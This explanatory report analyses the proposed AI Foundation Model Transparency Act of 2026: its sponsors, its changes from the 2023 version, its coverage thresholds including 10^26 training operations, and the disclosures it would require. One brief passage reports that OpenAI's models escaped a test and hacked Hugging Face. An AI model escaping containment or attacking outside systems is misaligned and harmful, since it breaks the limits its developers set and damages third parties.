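# The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026

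## What is the bill, and where did it come from?

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094) is a bill before the U.S. Congress that would require developers of the largest artificial intelligence models to disclose how they build and test them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition, would have one year from the bill's enactment to write the detailed rules. Developers would publish some of the information on their own websites and submit some to the FTC, which would display much the same public information on a central website. The disclosures would include the sources of a model's training data, the model's known risks and limits, its results on standard tests and the computing power behind it. The bill would not set a safety standard or require companies to get permission before releasing a model.

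Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the bill on 26 March 2026 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. The House referred it to its Committee on Energy and Commerce the same day. It would normally become law only after the committee approves it, the full House and then the Senate pass it in identical words, and the President signs it. A bill lapses if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress, and its supporters then have to reintroduce it under a new number. Beyer's first version, from December 2023, lapsed this way.

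If the bill became law, the FTC would have a year to issue rules, which would apply to developers 90 days later. If the agency used the full year, developers would have about fifteen months between enactment and their first duties.

### Basic concepts

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The bill defines it as a model that is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels), generally has at least one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), is designed for general output, and suits a wide range of contexts or tasks. One billion parameters is small by current standards, but the bill uses a separate definition, "covered entity", to limit its reach to large developers.

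The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make such a model. They first collect and clean the training data, meaning the text, images and other material from which the model learns. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it. Post-training then refines the result, for example by rewarding the outputs that people prefer. The bill defines training data as the data on which a model was trained and does not distinguish between these stages, so post-training examples would presumably count too.

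Inference is when a user runs a finished model to produce a result. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person asking an AI system to plan a trip. The model uses what it has learned about geography, transport and food to write an itinerary. Inference matters here because users type personal information into chatbots, and the bill would require developers to disclose whether and how they collect and keep that data.

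Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. One of the bill's tests for coverage is 10^26 operations. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need almost 3,200 years to reach that number, and ten thousand such chips running nonstop would need nearly four months.

A system card or model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's purpose, tests, limits and risks. The two names reflect the distinction between a model and the product around it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing.

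### The sponsors and their reasons

Beyer co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus and is studying part-time for a master's degree in machine learning at George Mason University, according to his office's *Beyer, Lawler, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency*. He and Jacobs both served on the House's bipartisan task force on AI, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*. Lawler is the bill's Republican co-lead, a role no one filled on the 2023 version. A second Republican, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, signed on a week later.

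The three gave their reasons in a joint press release, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026). They argued that the public generally cannot find out what data a model learned from or how its developer trained and tested it. Flaws in that data or training sometimes lead models to give inaccurate or biased answers, which can hurt people when someone relies on them for health questions, loans, housing, federal grants or law enforcement. Beyer said that people commonly describe foundation models as a "black box". He thought more information about how a developer built a model would help users decide whether to trust it for a given purpose, and that this matters most where bias could lead to a refused loan or a faulty medical decision.

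Jacobs and Lawler emphasized other reasons for the bill. Jacobs argued that trust will determine which countries and developers win the global AI race, and called transparency the first step towards detecting harms and assigning responsibility for them. Lawler called for accountability and for action before the technology gets ahead of sensible limits, citing national security as well as consumer protection. The release included endorsements from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group; the performers' union SAG-AFTRA; and the nonprofit Mental Health America.

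The phrase "black box" covers two problems, and the bill would address only the first. The first is that the public may not know which data a developer used or which tests it ran. The developer does know, and a law can require it to disclose them. The second is that developers themselves often don't know why a model gave a particular answer. Bengio and colleagues report that even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why models behave as they do. An applicant whom a lender turned down on a model's advice would not learn the reason from a published summary of training data, but a lender choosing between models might learn something useful, such as how each had performed in tests on loan decisions. The sponsors also cite no actual case in their release of someone losing out on a home or a loan because of a foundation model, so they are arguing from what could happen.

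Beyer does not want the bill to make companies reveal their algorithms or mathematics. "We don't want them giving away their secret sauce," he said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026). The bill's official long title refers to information about "the training data and algorithms" in foundation models, and some press coverage repeated the phrase, but none of the eight items of information that the FTC would have to require is the algorithm itself. Beyer also said that the sponsors had talked many times with model developers and had tried to minimise objections, aiming for something between the European Union's heavier regulation and no regulation.

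### The 2023 bill

Beyer introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (H.R. 6881) on 22 December 2023 with Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat who then co-chaired the AI caucus. The bill would have given the FTC nine months to write its rules.

Beyer and Eshoo's bill took its definition of a foundation model almost word for word from the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden had signed eight weeks earlier. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that learns from broad data, generally uses self-supervision, has at least tens of billions of parameters, applies across a wide range of contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The bill kept this structure but lowered the minimum size to one billion parameters. The order required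 developers to inform only the government, whereas the bill would have required them to inform the public as well. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), which removed the definition's basis in federal policy.

Copyright was the other starting point. The bill's first finding was that lawsuits and public concern about infringement had grown along with public access to AI. It listed three cases: one by unnamed plaintiffs against the software platform GitHub, and two against the image-generator company Stability AI, from the photo agency Getty Images and from a group of artists. A later finding declared transparency necessary both to protect consumers and "to assist copyright owners with enforcing their copyright protections". The bill would have required the FTC to consult the Register of Copyrights,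 who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, and to consider making developers disclose whatever information copyright owners needed to enforce their rights. Five days after the bill's introduction, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training, as Nextgov's *Bill sets transparency standards for AI models, including use of copyrighted material* reported.

The findings on harm described "countless instances" of inaccurate or biased output, in areas from facial recognition to health, loans and housing, but cited no study or case for any of these.

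The bill would have covered anyone offering a foundation model that generated more than 100,000 outputs a month or had more than 30,000 monthly users. These were low thresholds. A little over a thousand people each asking three questions a day would generate about 100,000 outputs a month.

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, gave an early outside assessment of the 2023 bill. It took a list of 100 indicators of what a developer can reveal about a model and counted how many each of six government policies would require. The bill matched 20, compared with 30 for the European Union's AI Act and five for Biden's order. Ten of the bill's 20 concerned the inputs to a model, such as the size and sources of its data. That was more than in any of the other five policies, and three of the six had no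 such requirement. The count somewhat overstates what the bill would have required, because the FTC would only have had to consider most of these items and could have left them out of the final rules.

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023 had four Democratic co-sponsors and no Republicans, and Congress took no action on it after the day it was introduced, according to the American Institute of Physics' tracker of science legislation.

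### What changed between the two versions

| | H.R. 6881 (2023) | H.R. 8094 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Leading sponsors | Beyer and Eshoo, both Democrats | Beyer and Jacobs, Democrats; Lawler, Republican |
| Deadline for the FTC's rules | 9 months after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Officials the FTC must consult | Heads of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the White House science office; Register of Copyrights | Heads of NIST and the White House science office; Secretary of Commerce |
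| Findings | Copyright lawsuits; inaccurate and biased output | None |
| Usage thresholds, per month | 100,000 outputs or 30,000 users | 10 million users or 10 million downloads |
| Other routes to coverage | None | Risky capabilities; training compute above 10^26 operations |
| List of information | FTC "shall consider" it | FTC "shall include" it |
| Open-source models | FTC to consider alternative provisions | Exemption for "fully open-source" models |
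| Disclosure through a system card | No provision | FTC must offer the option |
| Redactions | No provision | Allowed on security, safety and legal grounds, with a brief justification |
| Funding | $10 million for 2025, then $3 million a year | No provision |

The version of the bill now before the U.S. Congress omits all the earlier copyright material, namely the findings, any mention of the Register of Copyrights, and the clause about helping rights holders. Findings impose no duties, so removing them mainly affects how a court might read the law. Removing the clause matters more, because the FTC would no longer have to consider what rights holders need to know. Developers would still have to summarise the sources of their training data, and the sponsors still present the bill as useful to artists and creators. One of the main disputes about the bill is whether these summaries would lead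 to more copyright lawsuits.

The 2026 bill covers some models that the 2023 bill did not, even though it raised the user threshold from 30,000 a month to 10 million. In 2023, a test for dangerous capabilities was part of the definition of a foundation model, so a provider had duties only if its model was both risky and in wide enough use. In 2026, risk became one of four separate routes to coverage. The 2023 bill would have excluded both a model with a few hundred users and a strong ability to help with cyberattacks and a chatbot with 50 million users and no dangerous abilities, while the 2026 bill would cover both.

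The new version makes the disclosure requirements firmer but, in places, less detailed. Changing "shall consider" to "shall include" would stop the FTC from dropping items from the list. But the new list replaces "the sources of training data" in the 2023 version with "a sufficiently detailed summary" of them, and the description of the data's size and composition need only be "broad". It omits an item on how developers label their data and check the labels, and another that would have let the FTC add anything it judged necessary. It adds the languages a model supports, its knowledge cutoff date, procedures for handling adverse incidents, and the developer's efforts to follow a model specification, a document that describes how a model should behave.

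Several of the additions would make compliance easier. A developer could meet some or all of the requirements by putting the required information in a system card or model card, which the leading companies already publish in some form. It could redact information where necessary for cybersecurity, public safety, national security or compliance with federal law, provided that it identified and briefly justified each redaction. Small and new businesses would get a three-month grace period without penalties, and the FTC would have to provide a technically proficient adviser to meet with them. The 2026 text would give the agency more to do than the 2023 text did, but it authorises no money for any of this.

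The language about discrimination also changed. The 2023 announcement, printed in full in Falls Church News-Press' *Beyer, Eshoo Introduce Landmark AI Regulation Bill* (2023), warned that flawed training often produces "racial or gendered bias" and mentioned predictive policing. The 2026 announcement omits both phrases, although Beyer's statement is otherwise nearly the same. In the bill's list of sensitive subjects, "policing, including predictive policing" became "law enforcement", and the examples of vulnerable groups changed from children and protected classes to minors and seniors. The sponsors' release gives no reason for these edits. The search for a Republican co-lead would explain them, but the new test for risky capabilities added a mention of civil rights.

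### A leftover clause

Both the 2023 and 2026 bills would let the FTC adjust the coverage thresholds by regulation. In the 2023 bill, the first threshold, in subparagraph (A)(i) of the definition of a covered entity, was 100,000 monthly outputs. The 2026 bill deletes the output count and puts the test for risky capabilities in that subparagraph. It keeps the 2023 updating clause, which would let the FTC "update the number of monthly output instances for purposes of subparagraph (A)(i)", even though that subparagraph no longer contains one.

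These words would most likely have no effect. An FTC that wanted to bring back an output threshold might cite them, but the power to update a number hardly includes the power to create one. The clause would give the FTC express authority to revise the thresholds for users, downloads and computing power, but not the capability test, which is the vaguest of the four and the most likely to need revision as models improve. The House committee could remove the stray words with a one-line amendment, but it would have to add new language to give the FTC authority over the capability test.

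## Which companies and models would the bill cover?

Under subsection (l), a company would have duties only if it offers a foundation model and is a covered entity, which means that the model meets at least one of four conditions on capability, users, downloads or training compute. The makers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs gives as examples of chatbots, would almost certainly meet both requirements. The sponsors say they want to protect small deployers and researchers and to concentrate on the "highest-impact" models, but the bill's wording is broader than those aims in some places and narrower in others.

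### The foundation model test

A model must meet all five parts of the definition: broad training data, self-supervision, size, generality of output and wide applicability. Specialised systems fall outside it. A fraud detector trained on one bank's transactions lacks broad data, and a chess engine lacks generality. A biology model trained only on genetic sequences would probably fall outside too, even if it could help someone design a dangerous virus, because the condition on risky capabilities applies only to foundation models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, leaves open whether thresholds should also cover particularly dangerous narrow systems. Image generators are harder to classify. They produce only images, but the last part of the definition accepts any model that can produce a wide range of outputs.

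The bill's size requirement is that a model "generally" contains at least one billion parameters. Because any given model has a fixed number of parameters, "generally" presumably describes a typical feature rather than a strict minimum. A model with 800 million parameters could then qualify if it met the other requirements. The law firm Alston & Bird omits "generally" from its summary and treats one billion as a strict minimum. The difference matters mainly for small models that run on phones, which could reach 10 million downloads a month with fewer than a billion parameters.

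A model would still meet the definition if its developer provided it with safeguards meant to keep users from accessing unsafe capabilities.

### The four conditions

A covered entity can be any person, partnership or corporation under the FTC's ordinary jurisdiction. The bill could also cover communications carriers and non-profits, which normally fall outside that jurisdiction. Including non-profits matters because some research institutes release their own models. The FTC Act's exceptions for banks, federal credit unions and airlines would remain. A bank that built its own model to assess loan applicants would therefore have no duties under the bill, although loan decisions are among the sponsors' main examples of harm.

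The organisation must also provide "use of or services from" a foundation model that meets any one of these conditions:

- **Capability:** the model performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, on tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, the national economy, consumer protection, civil rights, or public health or safety.
- **Users:** the model has more than 10 million monthly users, including people who use it through another company's product.
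- **Downloads:** the model has more than 10 million monthly downloads, if it is of a kind that a user typically downloads once.
- **Compute:** the model took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

The capability condition sets no numerical threshold and names no benchmark. A model that is good at ranking job applicants could pose a risk to civil rights, and one that writes persuasive letters could put consumers at risk by helping fraudsters. On a broad reading, almost every capable general model would qualify, and the other three conditions would add little. On a narrow reading, the condition would cover only models with unusual abilities in areas such as hacking or biological weapons. The developer of a mid-sized model could not tell from the bill alone which reading applied.

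The user condition is simpler, but the bill does not define "user." The term clearly covers someone who types a question into ChatGPT, but it may not cover someone who reads an AI-written summary above search results. And since ChatGPT runs on several models, the FTC would have to decide whether to count each model's users separately.

These uncertainties would matter less for large companies, because a covered entity would have to submit and publish information on "each foundation model provided by the entity". A developer with one chatbot that has more than 10 million users would have to report on every foundation model it offers, however small or little used.

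The bill calls for transparency "before commercial deployment", when a new model has no users or downloads. An established developer would already be a covered entity because of its older models, but a start-up whose first model became unexpectedly popular would become one only after the time for pre-deployment disclosure had passed.

### How to calculate training compute

Developers and researchers usually estimate training compute from a model's size and the amount of data it processed. They measure the data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Passing one token through a model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. That gives a simple formula:

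training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A model with one trillion parameters (10^12) and 16.7 trillion training tokens (1.67 × 10^13) would need 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 operations to train, or almost exactly 10^26, the bill's threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, comes to 3.8 × 10^25, a little over a third of the threshold.

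A model's advertised size can be a poor guide to whether it crosses the compute threshold, because many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. The formula should count only those active parameters. If the trillion-parameter model in the example used a twentieth of its parameters for each token, training it on the same data would take only 5 × 10^24 operations.

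The formula describes pre-training, but the bill would also count the computing used in later training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and the training process rewards the good ones, so a developer would presumably have to add the operations used to produce all of those answers. The bill does not mention failed training runs or the computing another model uses to write artificial training data, so the FTC would have to decide whether those count.

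Outsiders often don't know a model's number of parameters or training tokens, so they mainly estimate its compute from hardware or test scores. A hundred thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. To infer compute from test scores, the research institute Epoch AI fitted curves to models whose compute it knew, then checked the method by hiding each known figure and predicting it. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model estimated at exactly 10^26 operations could easily be on either side of the threshold.

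### How many models are above the line?

There is no reliable current count. The best-known projection is Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model estimated to exceed 10^26 operations. It projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. These figures include only publicly known models prominent enough for Epoch AI's database, and count a model and its fine-tuned versions as one.

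An inventory from the same year listed 33 models at or above 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimated that only two of them, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26, and it called the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. It had no numerical estimate for several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Information has become scarcer since then. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that half of all models in the public data have no compute estimate, that most of those are frontier models, and that existing estimates can be off by as much as a factor of 30. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. In October 2026, the New York Times published a higher figure of nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compared that figure with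 18 quintillion for GPT-1 in 2018.

Some leading models may fall below the threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, some of them considerably fewer. They included models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement. McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress.

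| Model | Training operations | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, from hardware and training time |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, from parameters and data |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Below 10^26 | Anthropic's statement, reported by IT之家 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, speculative |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, from hardware and company statements |
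| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Nearly 10^27 | The New York Times, relayed by Parekh |

A law that relied on compute alone would miss those Claude models. H.R. 8094 would probably still cover them, through the capability or user condition or because Anthropic was already a covered entity through another model. The compute condition would matter most for a developer with few users whose model had no obviously dangerous abilities. That developer could privately conclude that it was under 10^26 and disclose nothing, and outsiders would have no good way to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing compute rules also rely on companies' own figures.

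### Small firms that use a large company's model

Suppose a company with five employees sells a tool that drafts letters for landlords. The company has written instructions and a web page, and it sends each customer's request to an OpenAI model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. It has 300 customers and has never trained a model.

Read literally, the bill would make this company a covered entity because the company provides services from a model with more than 10 million users. That threshold applies to the model rather than to the company. The same reasoning would apply to thousands of other small businesses. Two state laws on frontier AI avoid this result. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on model developers. Both also use annual revenue above $500 million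 to define a "large" developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). H.R. 8094 has no revenue test.

The sponsors almost certainly did not intend this. They promised to protect small deployers, and several parts of the bill are more consistent with that promise than with the literal reading. The user condition also counts the users of "second party entities", which suggests that the drafters thought of such firms as customers of a covered developer. The bill would also have the FTC publish recommendations for "downstream deployers" that are not covered entities, which implies that some deployers are not covered. This is weaker evidence, because a firm using an obscure model would not be covered under either reading.

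Under the literal reading, the letter-drafting company would also have to disclose information about OpenAI's training data, which it does not have. It might not know when its duties began, because that would depend on how many people used OpenAI's model elsewhere. The FTC could reduce the problem by letting such companies link to the developer's page. Congress could remove it by limiting the definition to companies that train or substantially modify a model, but that would also exempt large cloud companies that rent out other developers' models.

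### Models built on other models

When a company derives a covered model from another covered model, the bill would require it to link to the base model's disclosure page, provided the base model complies with the rules. The company would also have to follow the FTC's requirements for any significant change, retraining or adaptation it makes. For example, a legal software firm that retrained a large general model on court decisions would link to the original developer's page for the general training data and describe the court decisions itself.

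This arrangement would spare the firm from describing work it did not do, but only if the base developer had complied. Otherwise, the firm would have nothing it was required to link to, and the bill does not specify whether it would have to supply the missing information or only describe its own changes. The bill also does not define a significant change. Retraining on millions of documents surely is one, but a new set of written instructions for an unchanged model may not be. The letter-drafting company might therefore count as a covered entity without having a derived model to which the lighter rule could apply.

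The compute condition is also ambiguous about derived models. It applies if a model "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, including computing "used by the entity" for the original run and later modifications. Suppose that a base model took 2 × 10^26 operations and the legal software firm used another 10^22 to retrain it. The new model is covered if the base model's operations count toward its total, but not if only the firm's own computing counts, because that is a ten-thousandth of the threshold. The first reading would cover every modified version of a very large model, including versions made by university researchers if they offered them to others. The second reading, which counts only the firm's own computing, fits the sponsors' aims better.

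### Open-weight and "fully open-source" models

The bill exempts a "fully open-source model" from the FTC's regulations but does not define the term. The definition matters because developers differ in how much they release. Some publish the weights (the trained parameters), the training data and the code, as the Allen Institute for AI has done with its Olmo models. Many more publish only the weights, which lets anyone run and modify the model without learning what went into it.

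The word "fully" suggests that releasing weights alone would not qualify a model for the exemption, and the bill's purpose supports this reading. A summary would add little if a developer had already published its data, but exempting a developer that keeps its data secret would defeat the bill's main aim. The download condition also supports this reading, because it applies to models that users download and would cover very little if every model with downloadable weights were exempt.

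Developers could still argue over whether they qualify for the open-source exemption. A company might publish its code and a general description of its data but withhold the data itself, perhaps because it contains copyrighted books or personal information. AlgeriaTech's *The Bill That Tests Washington’s AI Patience* cites unnamed critics who say that "open-source" is a spectrum and that some open-weight releases include neither training data nor a description of the methods. It concludes that the FTC would have to define the exemption precisely. Very few important models would qualify if the FTC required the complete data, but accepting a description could let developers easily avoid the more detailed rules.

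The question is especially important for Chinese models. DeepSeek's V4 Preview, released openly in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to the marketing firm Digital Applied. Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi model families are also known for open-weight releases. 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, an article from August 2026, puts Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion parameters and Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. All three models are more than a thousand times the size given in the foundation model definition. If their developers kept the training data private, as Chinese developers usually have, the models would not be fully open-source in the stricter sense.

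However, they might not exceed 10^26 training operations. If Kimi K3 used a twentieth of its parameters for each token, it would have needed about 119 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, seven times as many as in the earlier example. Coverage might then depend on capability or popularity. Popularity is hard to measure for open-weight models because people copy, compress and reshare them. A cloud company can download a model once and serve it to a million people, whom the original developer cannot count. The capability condition would be easier to apply to open-weight models than to others, since it includes what a model could do after easy modification, and anyone with the weights can modify the model.

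Even if a Chinese model were covered, its developer might ignore the FTC. The agency could more easily reach American cloud companies that run the model for customers, since they also provide services using it. Those companies would know how they had set up the model but, like the letter-drafting firm, would not know what data its developer had used.

### Models used only inside a company

The bill would probably not require AI companies to disclose anything about a model they use only internally. Companies often use a model this way for months before releasing it, and may never release it. The bill's duties concern models that a covered entity provides, and in ordinary English a company does not provide a service when its own staff use its own tool. The phrase "before commercial deployment" would require disclosure shortly before a launch, but only for models that are going to be launched.

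The bill might not cover a company that uses an unreleased model to write software it sells or to produce training data for a public chatbot. But a regulator could argue that customers were receiving services from the unreleased model. That argument is stronger when the model answers customers' requests than when employees use it as a tool, and the bill gives no guidance on cases in between.

Models can do harm before anyone offers them to the public. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The California law had not covered the hack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), and McCandlish blamed the law's reliance on the 10^26 threshold. H.R. 8094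 would avoid that problem, because ChatGPT's users would make OpenAI a covered entity whatever its models' training compute. But the bill would still not require any information about a model under test unless OpenAI provided that model to others.

### Relief for small and new businesses

A small business that became a covered entity would get help but would not be exempt. Besides providing the adviser and the three-month grace period, the FTC would have to publish sample guidance and a machine-readable template, which it would develop with NIST. The business would still have to comply during the grace period, but it would not face penalties.

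The bill uses the Small Business Act's definition of a small business, which sets different size limits for different industries. It defines a new business as one that has operated for less than a year, regardless of size or funding. An AI laboratory that raised several billion dollars at its founding would therefore qualify for the same help as the letter-drafting company, as long as it became a covered entity within its first year of operation.

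The three-month grace period could run out before a business has any duties under the bill. It begins when the business becomes a covered entity, and a business that already met the definition would arguably become one when the bill took effect. Its first duties could come as much as fifteen months later. The FTC might avoid this problem by treating businesses as covered entities only from the day the rules applied. It could also offer more help than the bill lists, because the bill would give it a general instruction to reduce the burden on these businesses.

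If the literal reading of "covered entity" prevailed, the adviser would be the most expensive part, because the FTC would have to offer several meetings to every small firm that had built a product on a popular model, without any new funding.

### Changing the numbers

Before raising or lowering the numerical thresholds, the FTC would have to consult the same three officials as for its disclosure rules. It would then go through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposal and takes comments before issuing a final rule. The bill sets no upper or lower limit on the thresholds and lets the FTC choose whatever it "considers appropriate". By contrast, when the California Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions in SB 53, it must consider whether they are simple to apply and whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

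Some power of this kind is necessary. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that any legal threshold for frontier AI needs to be adjustable, and gives pre-training compute as an example of a measure that can go wrong. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would grow more than sevenfold in the fifteen months that could pass before developers' first duties take effect.

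It is less clear whether the FTC should raise or lower the compute threshold. Epoch AI projects more than 200 models by 2030, so the FTC may need to raise the threshold to keep the rules focused on the largest ones. But better algorithms now let developers build very capable models with less computing, which is a reason to lower it. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, and McCandlish expects that change to affect his own company more than most others. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that 10^25 is about a hundredth of what leading models use and would burden smaller developers with costs that richer rivals could absorb, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

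That dispute is about safety legislation, which would probably cost developers more than the disclosures in H.R. 8094. It is still relevant to the FTC's choice because the bill would apply the compute threshold to every developer, regardless of revenue. Anthropic's proposal covers only large developers, and the bill would not expressly allow the FTC to add such a limit. If the FTC lowered the threshold to 10^25 to cover efficient frontier models, it would also cover small developers with few users, whom the sponsors have promised to protect.

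## What would developers have to disclose, and what could they withhold?

Subsection (b) of the bill lists eight items of information that the FTC would have to include in its rules. The FTC would decide how much detail each item needs. It would also decide how much of that detail the public sees, because the list does not separate public from confidential information.

### The eight items

Item 1 is a "sufficiently detailed summary" of where the training data comes from, how the developer collects it, and whether and how the developer collects and keeps data during inference. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under European Union law, shows what such a summary could look like. The seven-page document names one large public dataset, Common Crawl (a free archive of web pages), and GPTBot, OpenAI's own program for visiting and copying web pages.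 OpenAI also used data from unnamed partners, data generated by its older models, examples of office work that it created with experienced professionals, and conversations from products such as ChatGPT where users' settings allowed this.

The summary is vaguer about websites. In the field for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists kinds of site, such as patent repositories and document-sharing services, without naming any. A newspaper could not tell from this whether its articles were in the data. OpenAI also says the data was collected from about March 2013 to May 2026. The company was founded in December 2015, so its own crawler cannot have collected all of it.

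The part of item 1 about inference matters most to people who type private matters into a chatbot. A useful disclosure would cover what the company stores, for how long, and whether it trains models on it. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi's blog review of an earlier Claude system card, reports that users of Claude Fable 5 had to accept 30-day retention of their data. OpenAI's summary confirms that the company may train on users' conversations but gives no retention period, and the European form has no field for one.

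Item 2 is a "broad description" of the size and composition of the data, including types of demographic and language information. The European form offers three size ranges for each kind of material, and OpenAI ticked the highest every time: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The highest ranges have no upper limit, so a developer with 11 trillion tokens and one with 100 trillion would tick the same box.

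The demographic part is harder to interpret. It could mean listing the kinds of personal details that appear in the data, such as age or sex, or estimating how well the data represents different groups of people. Estimates would be more useful for detecting bias, one of the sponsors' main concerns. But most web pages do not give their author's age or ethnicity, and a developer that tried to infer them might invade people's privacy, which the item tells developers to consider. OpenAI's summary describes the languages in its data but not demographics.

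Item 3 is a description of "data governance procedures", a term the bill does not define. It presumably means the rules a developer uses to decide what data to collect, keep and remove. OpenAI, for example, says in its summary that its crawler is designed to follow robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers what they may copy. The company also says it uses a U.S. government list of piracy markets as one signal for excluding sites, and filters the data to reduce personal information and remove illegal material. It gives no results for any of these steps, such as how much personal information remained after filtering.

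Item 4 covers the model's intended purposes, its foreseen limitations or risks, its version and release date, its knowledge cutoff date, an overview of past edits, and the procedures for monitoring and responding to adverse incidents. The knowledge cutoff is the date at which a model's training data ends, though one date may not apply to every domain. In its model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google DeepMind gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that the model's knowledge may end in January 2025 in some domains.

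Developers already keep some records of changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with a change log that has six entries for September, its first month. One corrects the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because OpenAI had misconfigured the earlier test. But most of the entries record edits to the document rather than changes to the model, which are what item 4 covers. The last part of item 4 would require developers to describe their procedures for dealing with incidents, but not to report any particular incident.

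Item 5 is "a list of or information about" the languages a model supports. Because either is enough, a developer might satisfy it by describing the model as multilingual. A list alone would not tell a Hausa speaker much either, because a model can support Hausa and still make many more mistakes in it than in English.

Item 6 is a description of the developer's efforts to align the model, and its transparency, with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (voluntary guidance on handling the risks of AI), a similar technical standard that the federal government has approved, or a model specification. A developer could choose the model specification and disregard NIST's framework. Developers write these specifications themselves, so item 6 would mostly let the public compare a company's work with its own promises. The wording, "the model specification of any covered entity", would even allow one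 developer to cite another's. Item 6 requires only a description, so a developer that had made very little effort could comply by saying so.

Item 7 is the longest. It covers a model's performance on "public or industry standard benchmarks", and the precautions the model takes where the risk of inaccurate or harmful information is higher. The bill names twelve fields:

- medicine and health
- biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons
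- national security
- cybersecurity
- threats to critical infrastructure
- elections
- law enforcement
- loan or housing decisions
- education
- employment or hiring decisions
- public services
- information about vulnerable populations, including minors and seniors

The developer could run the tests itself, since the bill accepts results that are "self-driven or through audit". It might not need to test every field, because the list of fields is part of the clause on precautions. A developer could therefore argue that it had to explain how its model handles questions about loans, but not measure how well it does so. The list also applies only "if such model responds to such questions", so a developer whose model refused every question about nuclear weapons might not need to include an entry for that subject.

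The Act's reference to public or industry-standard benchmarks could leave out some of the most informative tests. OpenAI scored GPT-6 Astra's safety partly on a set of difficult conversations drawn from real use, which it built because its older tests had become too easy. Such a private test may not count as an industry standard. The FTC could make models easier to compare by naming a benchmark for each field, but it would have to replace the benchmarks often. OpenAI warns that even its own scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because the policies, graders and datasets change.

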